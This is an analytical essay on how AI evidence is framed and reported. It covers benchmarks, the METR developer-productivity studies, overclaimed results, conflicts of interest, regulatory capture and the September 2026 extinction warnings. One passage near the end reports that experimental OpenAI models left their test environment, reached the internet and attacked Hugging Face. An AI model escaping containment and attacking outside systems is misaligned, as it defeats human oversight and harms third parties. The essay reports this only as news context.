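The best models' actual results were close to that last case. The top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across a whole family, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. Weaker models did far worse, and one scored only 18.6%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on questions about text and symbols. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) has similar examples from another test. Given a photograph of a library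 shelf with visible gaps, three leading models each answered on all three attempts that two more books wouldn't fit.

Two headlines about the exam show how easily both camps can use one result. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) led with the best model's success rate on easy questions. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) used the same score under a headline that ended "and the Best Models Still Fail". Faisal's summary wrongly added that the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time". The 8% is the share of question families in which the model made at least one mistake. It got only 2% to 4% of individual answers wrong.

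The exam can't show how often AI fails at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions to expose its errors. They started from social media posts about embarrassing errors, then kept a new question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once and it had "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, and they described it openly. But someone who learned about AI only from these questions, or only from reading about theorems, would be in the position of Koehler's participants, who let a vivid film review distract them from the full count. Morris warns that people who assume AI's skills are distributed like a human's will use it for jobs it can't yet do.

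### Developers who were 19% slower

A single striking result can serve a camp for years after the evidence has changed. One of the most widely quoted came from METR, the organisation that measures how long a software task AI can complete. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their own large projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each. The study defined the effect as

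*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted a reduction of almost 40%.

The experiment was careful, but its range of uncertainty ran from 2% to 39%. The programmers knew their code extremely well, which left AI less to add, and they mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in early 2025. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not mean AI was useless in other settings, or that later models wouldn't help in this one. An earlier trial found the opposite. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same assigned task and estimated that AI cut their time by about 21%, again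 with a wide range of uncertainty.

Some of the press coverage was fair. The full headline of *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) included the words "in one experiment". But Fortune published the story in January 2026, at least six months after the tests ended, which is a long time in AI.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, but it ran into selection problems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a growing number of programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

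Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves no time on seven of them but cuts the other three to half an hour each. In total, AI saves 4.5 of the 20 hours, or more than a fifth. If she keeps those three out of the experiment because she doesn't want to do them by hand, the researchers will find that AI saves no time.

From the raw results, METR estimated that ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, it estimated 4% less time, with a range that also included no change. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but called the data very weak evidence of how much.

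People who wanted a clear answer from METR's February 2026 update drew opposite conclusions. In April 2026 the blog post *METR's February 2026 Update* said developers were "still 19% slower with AI", while *METR's developer productivity research* warned of posts presenting the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Even if we accept the figure, those posts misread it, because someone who needs 18% less time for each task completes about 22% more tasks. Many people missed the correction. In *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, a blogger remembered that the first result had been "all over the place" but came across the February update only later.

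No later experiment has measured quite the same thing. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people who used Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others did in eight hours with an older model, Opus 4.6. That is a large gain, but everyone in the experiment had AI, so the result can't show how they would have done without it. METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with results between 1.1 and 2.9 times depending on the method. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anyone who still cites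 the 19% figure as a fact about today's AI is ignoring this later evidence, though the original finding that programmers misjudged their own speed remains a good reason to distrust testimonials.

### Failing pilots, hard puzzles and GPT-5

In August 2025 Fortune reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report drew on interviews with 52 organisations, a survey of 153 business leaders and a review of some 300 public AI projects. It found that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into full use. By those numbers, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the 95% had never run one. The report's summary contributed to the confusion by also stating that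 only 5% of pilots were earning significant money. The report's standard for success was also high, since a tool had to show a measurable financial effect within months.

The 95% figure was therefore a poor guide to whether AI worked, but later evidence partly supports the doubt behind it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Yet by the end of 2025 people were using AI for more of their work than most forecasters had expected, which is compatible with Hong's result because a tool can be useful to many workers before it can replace any of them.

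Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, used four kinds of puzzle to test models that write out their reasoning. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but every model failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. The Guardian reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in its headline, and many readers took the paper as proof that the models didn't really reason.

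A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would finish the seven-disk puzzle 88% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle only 36%. Some of the collapse could come from small errors adding up. Those errors can't explain all of it, because the models also began to reason less as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models failed. Critics also soon noticed that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that a model could solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a short program instead of listing every move.

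The narrow finding, that the models of early 2025 were bad at carrying out very long procedures by hand, may well have been right, but the wider conclusion did not hold up well. Within 18 months AI had produced a 17-million-line proof that passed every check, and in Humanity's First Exam extra reasoning helped most with text and symbols, the kind of material in Apple's puzzles.

OpenAI's GPT-5 followed in August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had likened it to an expert with a PhD. Users quickly posted its mistakes, and The New Yorker asked, "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" But measured progress had continued. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person two and a quarter hours, up from about an hour and a half for OpenAI's best model four months earlier. People were disappointed because they compared GPT-5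 with its advertising, which was a fair test of Altman's promises but a poor way to judge whether models were still improving. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not count the disappointment with GPT-5 as evidence for their view. In a section heading of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they suggested that readers whom GPT-5 had won over to that view might not have understood it. Their argument was about how slowly societies adopt technology, so one underwhelming model did little to support it.

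### An overclaimed success

Enthusiasts have made the same kind of error. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The site marked a problem as open if Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published. This was useful, because searching decades of papers in several languages is hard work, but it wasn't new mathematics. Weil deleted the post.

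Critics could fairly use the episode to show that the company's staff had not checked their claim, but it was much weaker evidence that AI couldn't solve such problems. Seven months later an OpenAI model resolved a well-known conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, and Bloom was among the mathematicians who wrote a paper discussing the proof. A reader who judged either announcement by its resemblance to the other would have been wrong about it.

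Mathematicians could expose Weil's error within days because the old papers were public. Engineering claims are often harder to check. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses one such claim to argue for independent evaluation.

### A press release about persistence

Exaggeration sometimes starts before reporters get involved. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) traces some AI hype to researchers, and universities add their own. On October 9, 2026, the University of California, Berkeley, issued a press release headlined "Using AI for just 10 minutes erodes your ability to persist at hard things".

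*Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?* (Cutts, 2026) describes a study in which researchers gave people fraction problems and reading questions, let some of them use AI for ten minutes, and then took it away. Those people gave up sooner than people who had never had it. Wrong answers had no consequences for either group. The biologist Carl Bergstrom compared this to asking people to dig holes, giving some of them shovels and others trowels, and taking the shovels away halfway through. People who lose a good tool may be annoyed or decide that the remaining work isn't worth the effort. To show that AI had eroded an ability, the researchers would need to test the same people days later on something new and include a group that lost some other tool, such as a calculator.

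Rachit Dubey, one of the study's authors, replied that the press was misrepresenting the work and that the authors weren't to blame. Bergstrom answered that they were, because a university press office lets researchers check what it writes about them and a newspaper usually doesn't. Cutts agrees with Bergstrom about press releases, which she calls advertisements in the shape of news stories. They seem right, since the claim Dubey objected to was in the release's headline. Dubey has a better case about newspapers, which he couldn't edit, though a reporter who trusted the release would have repeated its mistake in good faith.

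Cutts admits the headline delighted her because it was exactly what she wanted to believe. It would appeal to anyone who already dislikes AI, just as Weil's post appealed to people who expect AI to transform mathematics. An accurate but duller version would have been that people gave up sooner on fractions and reading questions after researchers took away their AI helper.

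## What AI companies, their critics and publishers gain from each story

People repeat a claim more readily when they want it to be true, and some of them also profit when others believe it. Cigarette companies had a simple interest in news about smoking, because they sold more cigarettes when people doubted that it killed. AI companies have conflicting interests, because describing a model as extremely powerful may attract investors and customers but also alarm politicians who could regulate the company. Critics of the industry and the newspapers that quote them also have something to gain. Technology companies have used several of the tobacco companies' methods, but no public documents comparable to the tobacco files show that AI companies planned to mislead anyone about their models.

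### Who gains from which belief

| | If people think AI is very able | If they think it isn't | If they think it is dangerous | If they think it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | More investment and customers | Less pressure for new rules | Possibly rules that small rivals can't afford | Fewer rules and more trust |
| Critics who think AI is oversold | Little | Readers and a reputation for good judgement | Support for rules on present harms | Little |
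| Groups that warn of extinction | A more urgent cause | Little | Donations and influence | Little |
| Lawyers, teachers and other professionals | Little, if AI could replace them | Safer jobs | Rules that protect their work | Little |
| Publishers | A richer industry to charge for their articles | Readers who still need reporters | Stories that people click on | Business partners with better reputations |

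The table includes professionals because AI could take over some of their work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, healthcare, finance, law and the media among the fields whose economic interests AI seems likely to challenge.

The motives in the table help a reporter decide what to check, but they don't show that anyone is wrong. An AI company would like investors to hear that its model can do an accountant's job, and regulators to hear that it is only a tool. A reporter can check whether the company's sales material matches its evidence to parliament.

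### Whether extinction warnings are marketing

Warning that a product could destroy civilisation also implies that it is remarkable. Kayser-Bril (2026) builds on this idea in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making. He argues that AI executives have reversed the tobacco industry's strategy by drawing attention to a possible future catastrophe instead of asking for more evidence of present harm. In his view, this made discrimination and deepfakes look minor while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, and it made the companies look like the only ones who could control their inventions. He points out that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

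Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 a group that included Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of the executives who signed kept to it. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of extinction. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's words in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Kayser-Bril says that official papers from earlier years never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks.

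Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't signed the March letter, and the May statement didn't ask for a pause, so the broken moratorium is evidence about Musk more than about them. A White House report of October 2016 did mention the fear that superintelligent machines could cause human extinction, though it advised against letting that fear shape current policy. And if the companies hoped that talk of larger risks would spare them from the AI Act, they had little success, because the version that became law in 2024 placed extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models that were absent from the Commission's 2021 draft.

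The warnings are also older than the companies. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* traces them to two overlapping movements, effective altruism and the rationalists, who try to improve their own reasoning and gather on the internet forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, fifteen years before OpenAI existed. The article is hostile to such warnings, but its best evidence counts against the theory that they are marketing. It quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, many of those leaders learned to fear AI from people with no product to sell. This doesn't explain why executives keep repeating the warnings, since they could sincerely believe them and also find them good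 for business.

Scientists outside the companies share the fear. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak about the dangers more freely, and Yoshua Bengio is a university professor. Their warnings deserve more weight than an executive's, for a reason that a little arithmetic makes clear. A warning is informative only if the speaker would have been less likely to give it had there been no danger. It multiplies the odds that the danger is real by

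P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it isn't).

Suppose an executive would warn of serious danger 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings attract attention. A reader who had put the chance of danger at 10% should raise it only to about 13% after hearing the warning. If a scientist with nothing to sell would warn 80% of the time if the danger were real but only 10% of the time if it weren't, her warning should raise the reader's estimate from 10% to about 47%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a reader who dismisses everything executives say about extinction should still consider what the scientists say. Ten scientists who all got the idea from the same book should count for less than ten who reached it separately. Many informed people also disagree with the scientists, including superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

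Frightening people has also lost the companies goodwill. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen attributes the industry's political troubles to public dislike of data centres and of AI systems that will supposedly "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), though many had local reasons such as electricity bills. This loss of goodwill is the weakest of the three replies to the marketing theory. Claypool thinks the companies underestimated the public's reaction, and marketing campaigns often fail, so a backlash that nobody foresaw can't show what the companies intended.

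Kayser-Bril himself doubts that executives agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. His account is plausible and may explain how some companies phrase and time their warnings. It does not explain well why so many people outside the companies believe those warnings, or the similar charge in September 2026 that a new round of warnings was a coordinated panic.

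### Rules that suit the largest companies

Stories about AI's dangers could also benefit AI companies by leading to regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Economists and political scientists call this regulatory capture. If a law made every AI developer pay for a $10 million safety audit each year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of it on the audit, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. The large company might support the law because it fears its own models, because the law would ruin its small rivals, or both.

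The details of a law can help tell these motives apart. New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for AI, applies only to large developers. A large company that supports it is accepting a cost that its small rivals avoid, so keeping out competitors is an unlikely motive.

Capture can also mean weak rules or none. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed policy experts about how companies influence American AI policy. The experts described agenda-setting, as well as influence over academic research and the media, which could shape what politicians believe before anyone drafts a law.

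Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, tried to list all the mechanisms by which industry and governments weaken AI regulation, and to count how often they appear in the news. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and identified 27 mechanisms in five groups. The mechanisms include lobbying, bribery, officials moving into industry jobs, breaking existing laws, hyping technology and playing down its risks. Two team members then read each of 100 news articles and marked every mechanism they found.

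The team drew a quarter of the articles at random from 100 that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories about AI regulation, published around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. The team found them by narrowing 24,629 search results, first to one reliable news agency and then by title and topic.

| | Articles shared by researchers | Reuters articles |
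|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances of capture mechanisms | 79 | 170 |
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that mention officials and industry swapping jobs | 24% | 5% |

The team counted 249 instances in total, and only 11 articles had none. Efforts to shape opinion and knowledge were among the most frequent, along with breaking or bending existing laws. Almost half of the articles also contained an argument that could justify capture. The most common of these, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

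The Reuters articles are the better sample, because people who worry about capture chose the others. The difference in lobbying between the two samples shows how much that selection matters. Even the Reuters figures depend heavily on judgement. The two readers of each article initially marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles, and had no mechanisms in common in 35. They resolved their differences by discussion, which removes careless mistakes, but another team might well have reached different numbers.

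Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what effect it has. Their definitions are also broad. One mechanism, "Government adopting industry framing", could easily cover a minister who studied the question and honestly concluded that strict rules would slow growth. The count doesn't separate officials captured by companies from those persuaded by a good argument. It also can't be used to test Kayser-Bril's theory, because the list has an entry for playing down risks but none for exaggerating them. Foundations and a British research council funded the team, not AI companies. That avoids one conflict of interest, but the researchers openly want to help people resist the industry, and they call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

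### "More evidence first"

Opponents of AI regulation often argue, reasonably, that governments should wait for better evidence. A government that regulates a technology it doesn't understand may aim at the wrong danger, block useful products and find the law hard to repeal. Forecasts of AI's progress have been wrong in both directions, which is another reason to be careful about writing them into law.

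Cigarette companies benefited from the same demand for decades. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Hiscott argues against waiting for such proof because good evidence about AI is unusually hard to get. Researchers mostly test models on standard sets of questions in a laboratory, while the public uses them in situations that nobody tested. AI companies do much of the safety research and have become more secretive about it since 2020. A government that waits for evidence therefore depends partly on companies that may not want to produce it.

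Hiscott proposes starting with rules that create evidence. Developers would register their models, document risky behaviour and keep monitoring the models after release, and independent institutes would study the risks. She distinguishes these duties from limits on what companies may sell, much as food labelling rules differ from a ban on an ingredient.

How much proof a rule needs depends on what it costs. If a rule costs *C* and would prevent harm worth *H* should the danger be real, it is worth having when the probability of danger is greater than

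*C* / *H*.

If a danger would cause $40 billion of harm, reporting duties that cost $2 billion and prevented it would be worth having if its probability were above 5%. A ban that also prevented it but cost $30 billion in lost benefits would need a probability above 75%. "More evidence first" is therefore a good argument against the ban but a poor one against the reporting duties, which would help supply that evidence. In practice, reporting alone wouldn't prevent all of the harm, so its threshold would be higher than 5%, though still far below the certainty that cigarette companies demanded.

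Some people worry that reporting duties will lead to bans. Hiscott correctly answers that a ban would require a separate law, but this is not very reassuring to people who expect lawmakers to pass one.

### Who pays for research

Hiscott also argues that industry money has compromised the evidence universities produce. She cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty, and 97% of those working on ethics, had at some point received money from large technology companies or worked for them. In another study, papers written entirely by industry researchers were about 73% more likely to be highly cited than papers written entirely by academics.

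These figures measure how common industry ties are, but not their effects. In the 88% figure, a short job years ago counts the same as a large current grant. Industry papers may attract more citations because companies have more computing power, rather than because anyone has distorted the field. Hinton worked at Google for years and still warned about AI. LEAP's results are also evidence against a strong effect, at least on forecasts, because knowing where experts worked barely helped to predict their forecasts.

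There is better evidence that a company has interfered with its own scientists. *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics* (Jones and Sunderland, 2025) describes a 2021 Reuters investigation into Google's review of papers on "sensitive topics". Legal, policy and public relations staff took part in the review, and reviewers demanded changes to at least three AI papers so that they wouldn't portray Google's technology negatively. A manager told researchers on another study to "take great care to strike a positive tone". A journalist who later cited one of those papers could have passed on a public relations edit without knowing it.

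Most of Jones and Sunderland's other examples concern social media. In 2025, for instance, former Meta researchers said that managers and lawyers had stopped work on harm to children. Kayser-Bril describes a 2026 trial in which experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. These cases closely parallel tobacco, and some of the same companies also build AI, but the cases aren't evidence about what any company knows or hides about its AI models. Jones and Sunderland work for Issue One, a group that campaigns for stricter technology laws, and their article presents all their examples as parts of one strategy.

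### AI money on both sides of an election

Reporters can't treat the AI industry as a single lobby, as they could the tobacco industry. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Most of the money came from two rival networks.

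| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, through a related nonprofit; its chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

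Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress and lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. A report that "the AI industry" had defeated Bores would omit that a network with AI money spent almost twice as much supporting him.

Anthropic gave its money on the condition that the nonprofit didn't use it for elections, according to Sledge. He also found that by late October the networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. The most they spent on any of those races was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

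A list of victories would give a different impression, because Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same effect with the cryptocurrency industry's main network, whose spokesman announced that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. In competitive races, it backed the winner in 10 out of 18. A reporter who printed only the first figure would have helped the network look more powerful than it was, and politicians who fear its money might have believed it.

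The public can look up most, but not all, of these donations. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The network didn't respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

None of this spending is manufactured doubt in itself, since a donor who wants light regulation can fund candidates who agree without deceiving anyone about what AI can do. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and his company's president later funded a campaign for light regulation, roughly as Kayser-Bril's theory predicts. But Anthropic's leaders also signed, and their company funds the other side, so a theory about "Big AI" as a whole can't explain both cases.

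### What publishers stand to gain

Newspapers report on AI companies while suing them, selling articles to them and accepting their grants. The Tow Center at Columbia University tracks these dealings, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Who Wins, Who Sues, Who Pays the Price* describes those of October 2026. The OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits, including 29 journalism organisations. USA Today Co. sued OpenAI for more than $250 million over copyright, and a group of Canadian news organisations sued Anthropic. Google signed deals with more than 400 publications to use their content for new AI features. More than 40 news organisations joined SPUR, a coalition that wants common standards for how AI companies use and pay for journalism. They included the New York Times, AFP and The Economist (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*).

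Readers can't easily avoid these conflicts by switching newspapers. An earlier tracker, *Platforms and Publishers*, listed 100 confirmed deals and 704 news brands by February 2025. The largest known deal, between News Corp and OpenAI, is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, according to Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026). A publisher may be suing one AI company while licensing articles to another and taking grants from a third.

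It is hard to predict how all this would slant the news. A publisher with a licensing deal might go easy on its partner. One that is suing might be harsher, but it wouldn't necessarily want AI to look weak, because to win damages for lost readers it has to argue that a chatbot is good enough to replace it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025) reports that nine regional newspapers that sued OpenAI and Microsoft accused them of building models that "pilfer, copy, memorize, and replicate" their work, and claimed that this was costing them readers and revenue.

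The Tow Center's tracker records deals and lawsuits between publishers and AI companies, but not their effect on coverage. Researchers could measure the effect of deals by comparing changes in coverage at newspapers that sign them with changes at similar newspapers that don't. If the share of critical stories about OpenAI fell from 40% to 33% at newspapers with deals, and from 41% to 35% at those without, the deals would account for only about one percentage point of the seven-point fall. Researchers who looked only at newspapers with deals could mistake a general change in the news for an effect of the deals.

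Jones and Sunderland offer weaker evidence about an older programme, Google's news initiative, which made 22 grants in Europe at the start of 2015. Later that year the European Union proposed a tax on platforms that host copyrighted material, and the European Commission filed antitrust charges. The number of grants rose to 276 by 2016 and fell sharply once the disputes were over. The pattern suggests that Google used the grants to win goodwill, though it doesn't show that any newspaper changed a story in return.

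Publishers also have an interest of their own, because frightening stories attract readers. Freethink collects examples from 2023. A Guardian journalist reported that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as one on best cases. A Financial Times essay that warned against "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the newspaper's website that day. Microsoft's chief technology officer said that a New York Times reporter's disturbing conversation with the company's chatbot was one of the newspaper's most-read stories ever. These examples are hand-picked and leave out alarming articles that flopped, but they suggest why an editor might choose a frightening headline without pressure from a company or a donor.

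### Donors who pay for AI reporting

Some AI journalism depends on donations. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, for example, pays for reporters to cover AI in newsrooms, and part of its money has come from donors who worry about catastrophic risk. Critics say such funding spreads panic. Tarbell says its donors have no say in what the reporters write.

That answer addresses whether donors give reporters orders, but not how their money affects the choice of subject. If a donor pays for ten extra reporters to cover the risks of AI, readers will see more stories about risk even if every reporter is independent. Whether that distorts the news depends on how much coverage the subject already had and whether the stories are accurate. The OpenAI Foundation's grants could likewise produce more stories about helpful uses of AI without anyone asking for them.

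Freethink complains that news stories rarely mention three donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, whom it holds responsible for hundreds of organisations devoted to AI's existential risks. It notes that the Future of Life Institute, which lobbies for strict rules on AI, received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. The complaint about disclosure is fair. Readers who hear from three institutes should know if the same person pays for all of them, because their agreement is then less impressive. But while the money explains how the warnings spread, it doesn't show that they are wrong. Yudkowsky's institute was also warning about AI long before most of the money arrived.

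Freethink's contrast between optimists who build AI and "doomsayers" who try to stop them doesn't fit its own evidence, because Habryka's list of people influenced by LessWrong consists largely of builders. Moskovitz is also hard to place in either camp. He co-founded Facebook and finances Open Philanthropy, which pays for policy fellows in Congress. Jones and Sunderland treat those fellowships as a way for large technology companies to influence lawmakers, while Freethink treats his money as part of a campaign against the companies' plans. A reporter who only traced the funding could write either story, and would still need to find out what the fellows advised.

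### What is on record and what is missing

Set beside the tobacco companies' methods, the evidence about AI is uneven.

| Method | Evidence for AI | What outsiders still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for outside research | Documented and common | Files showing that companies chose projects to distract from harm |
| Editing the company's own research | Documented at Google in at least three papers | How often AI companies do this now |
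| Publishing only favourable results | Alleged, for instance in Hiscott's account of a Meta model specially tuned for a test | The results that companies didn't publish |
| Demanding more proof | Documented as a public argument | Whether the people who make it privately accept the evidence |
| Supplying dissenting experts to the press | No example in Kayser-Bril's or Hiscott's account | Payments or instructions to such experts |
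| A joint plan to create doubt | None known, and Kayser-Bril doubts that executives made one to spread fear | Minutes or memos |

The most useful missing evidence would be a company's own dated estimates of what its models can do and how dangerous they are. Supran and colleagues could compare Exxon's private forecasts with its public statements because both had survived. A similar comparison could settle the argument about extinction warnings for at least one AI company. If its researchers privately put the chance of catastrophe at 1% while its executives told politicians 20%, Kayser-Bril would be right about that company. If the private figure was 20% and the executives called the models safe, the company would be doing what the cigarette makers did. If the private and public figures were similar, neither charge would hold, though the researchers could still be mistaken.

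Outsiders have seen little of this material, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. Lawsuits made the cigarette companies' files public, and the publishers' lawsuits may do the same for AI companies' files, but lawyers in a copyright case will mainly ask which articles a company copied rather than what its staff believed about existential risk.

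## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and how they were covered

In September 2026 some AI company staff voluntarily told the public what they believed about existential risk. A researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. A senior colleague agreed that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive called for slower progress. Within a week President Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and a technical disagreement had become partisan. Reporters mostly quoted these people accurately, but did little to help readers distinguish an attack that had already happened from forecasts that nobody could yet check.

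### From a test environment to Truth Social

The warnings followed a real incident in July, when experimental OpenAI models left their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. Calls to slow down had also begun before September. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*, a report by the news agencies AFP and Reuters, Anthropic had called in early June for companies to slow or suspend development. In late July OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to help control the pace of development.

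On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people developing AI sincerely thought it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, known as alignment science, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans is ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

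That Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) wrote that his company had long sought a middle way between building AI too fast and not building it, but that AI companies now had to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk backed Amodei the same day.

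Trump responded on Sunday at his golf course in Ireland, telling reporters that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that wouldn't happen. On Monday, September 14, he posted about AI six times on his network, Truth Social. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), an AFP story, quotes one post in which he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and described the hoax as the idea that AI would destroy the world and that robots would march into cities. He called it wilder than "the Global Warming Scam".

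### How the dispute became partisan

The disagreement had not followed party lines until then. Musk, who had attended Trump's inauguration, wrote that "Dario is right". Two days before Trump's posts, Day (2026) reported the essay for The American Conservative under the neutral headline *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*.

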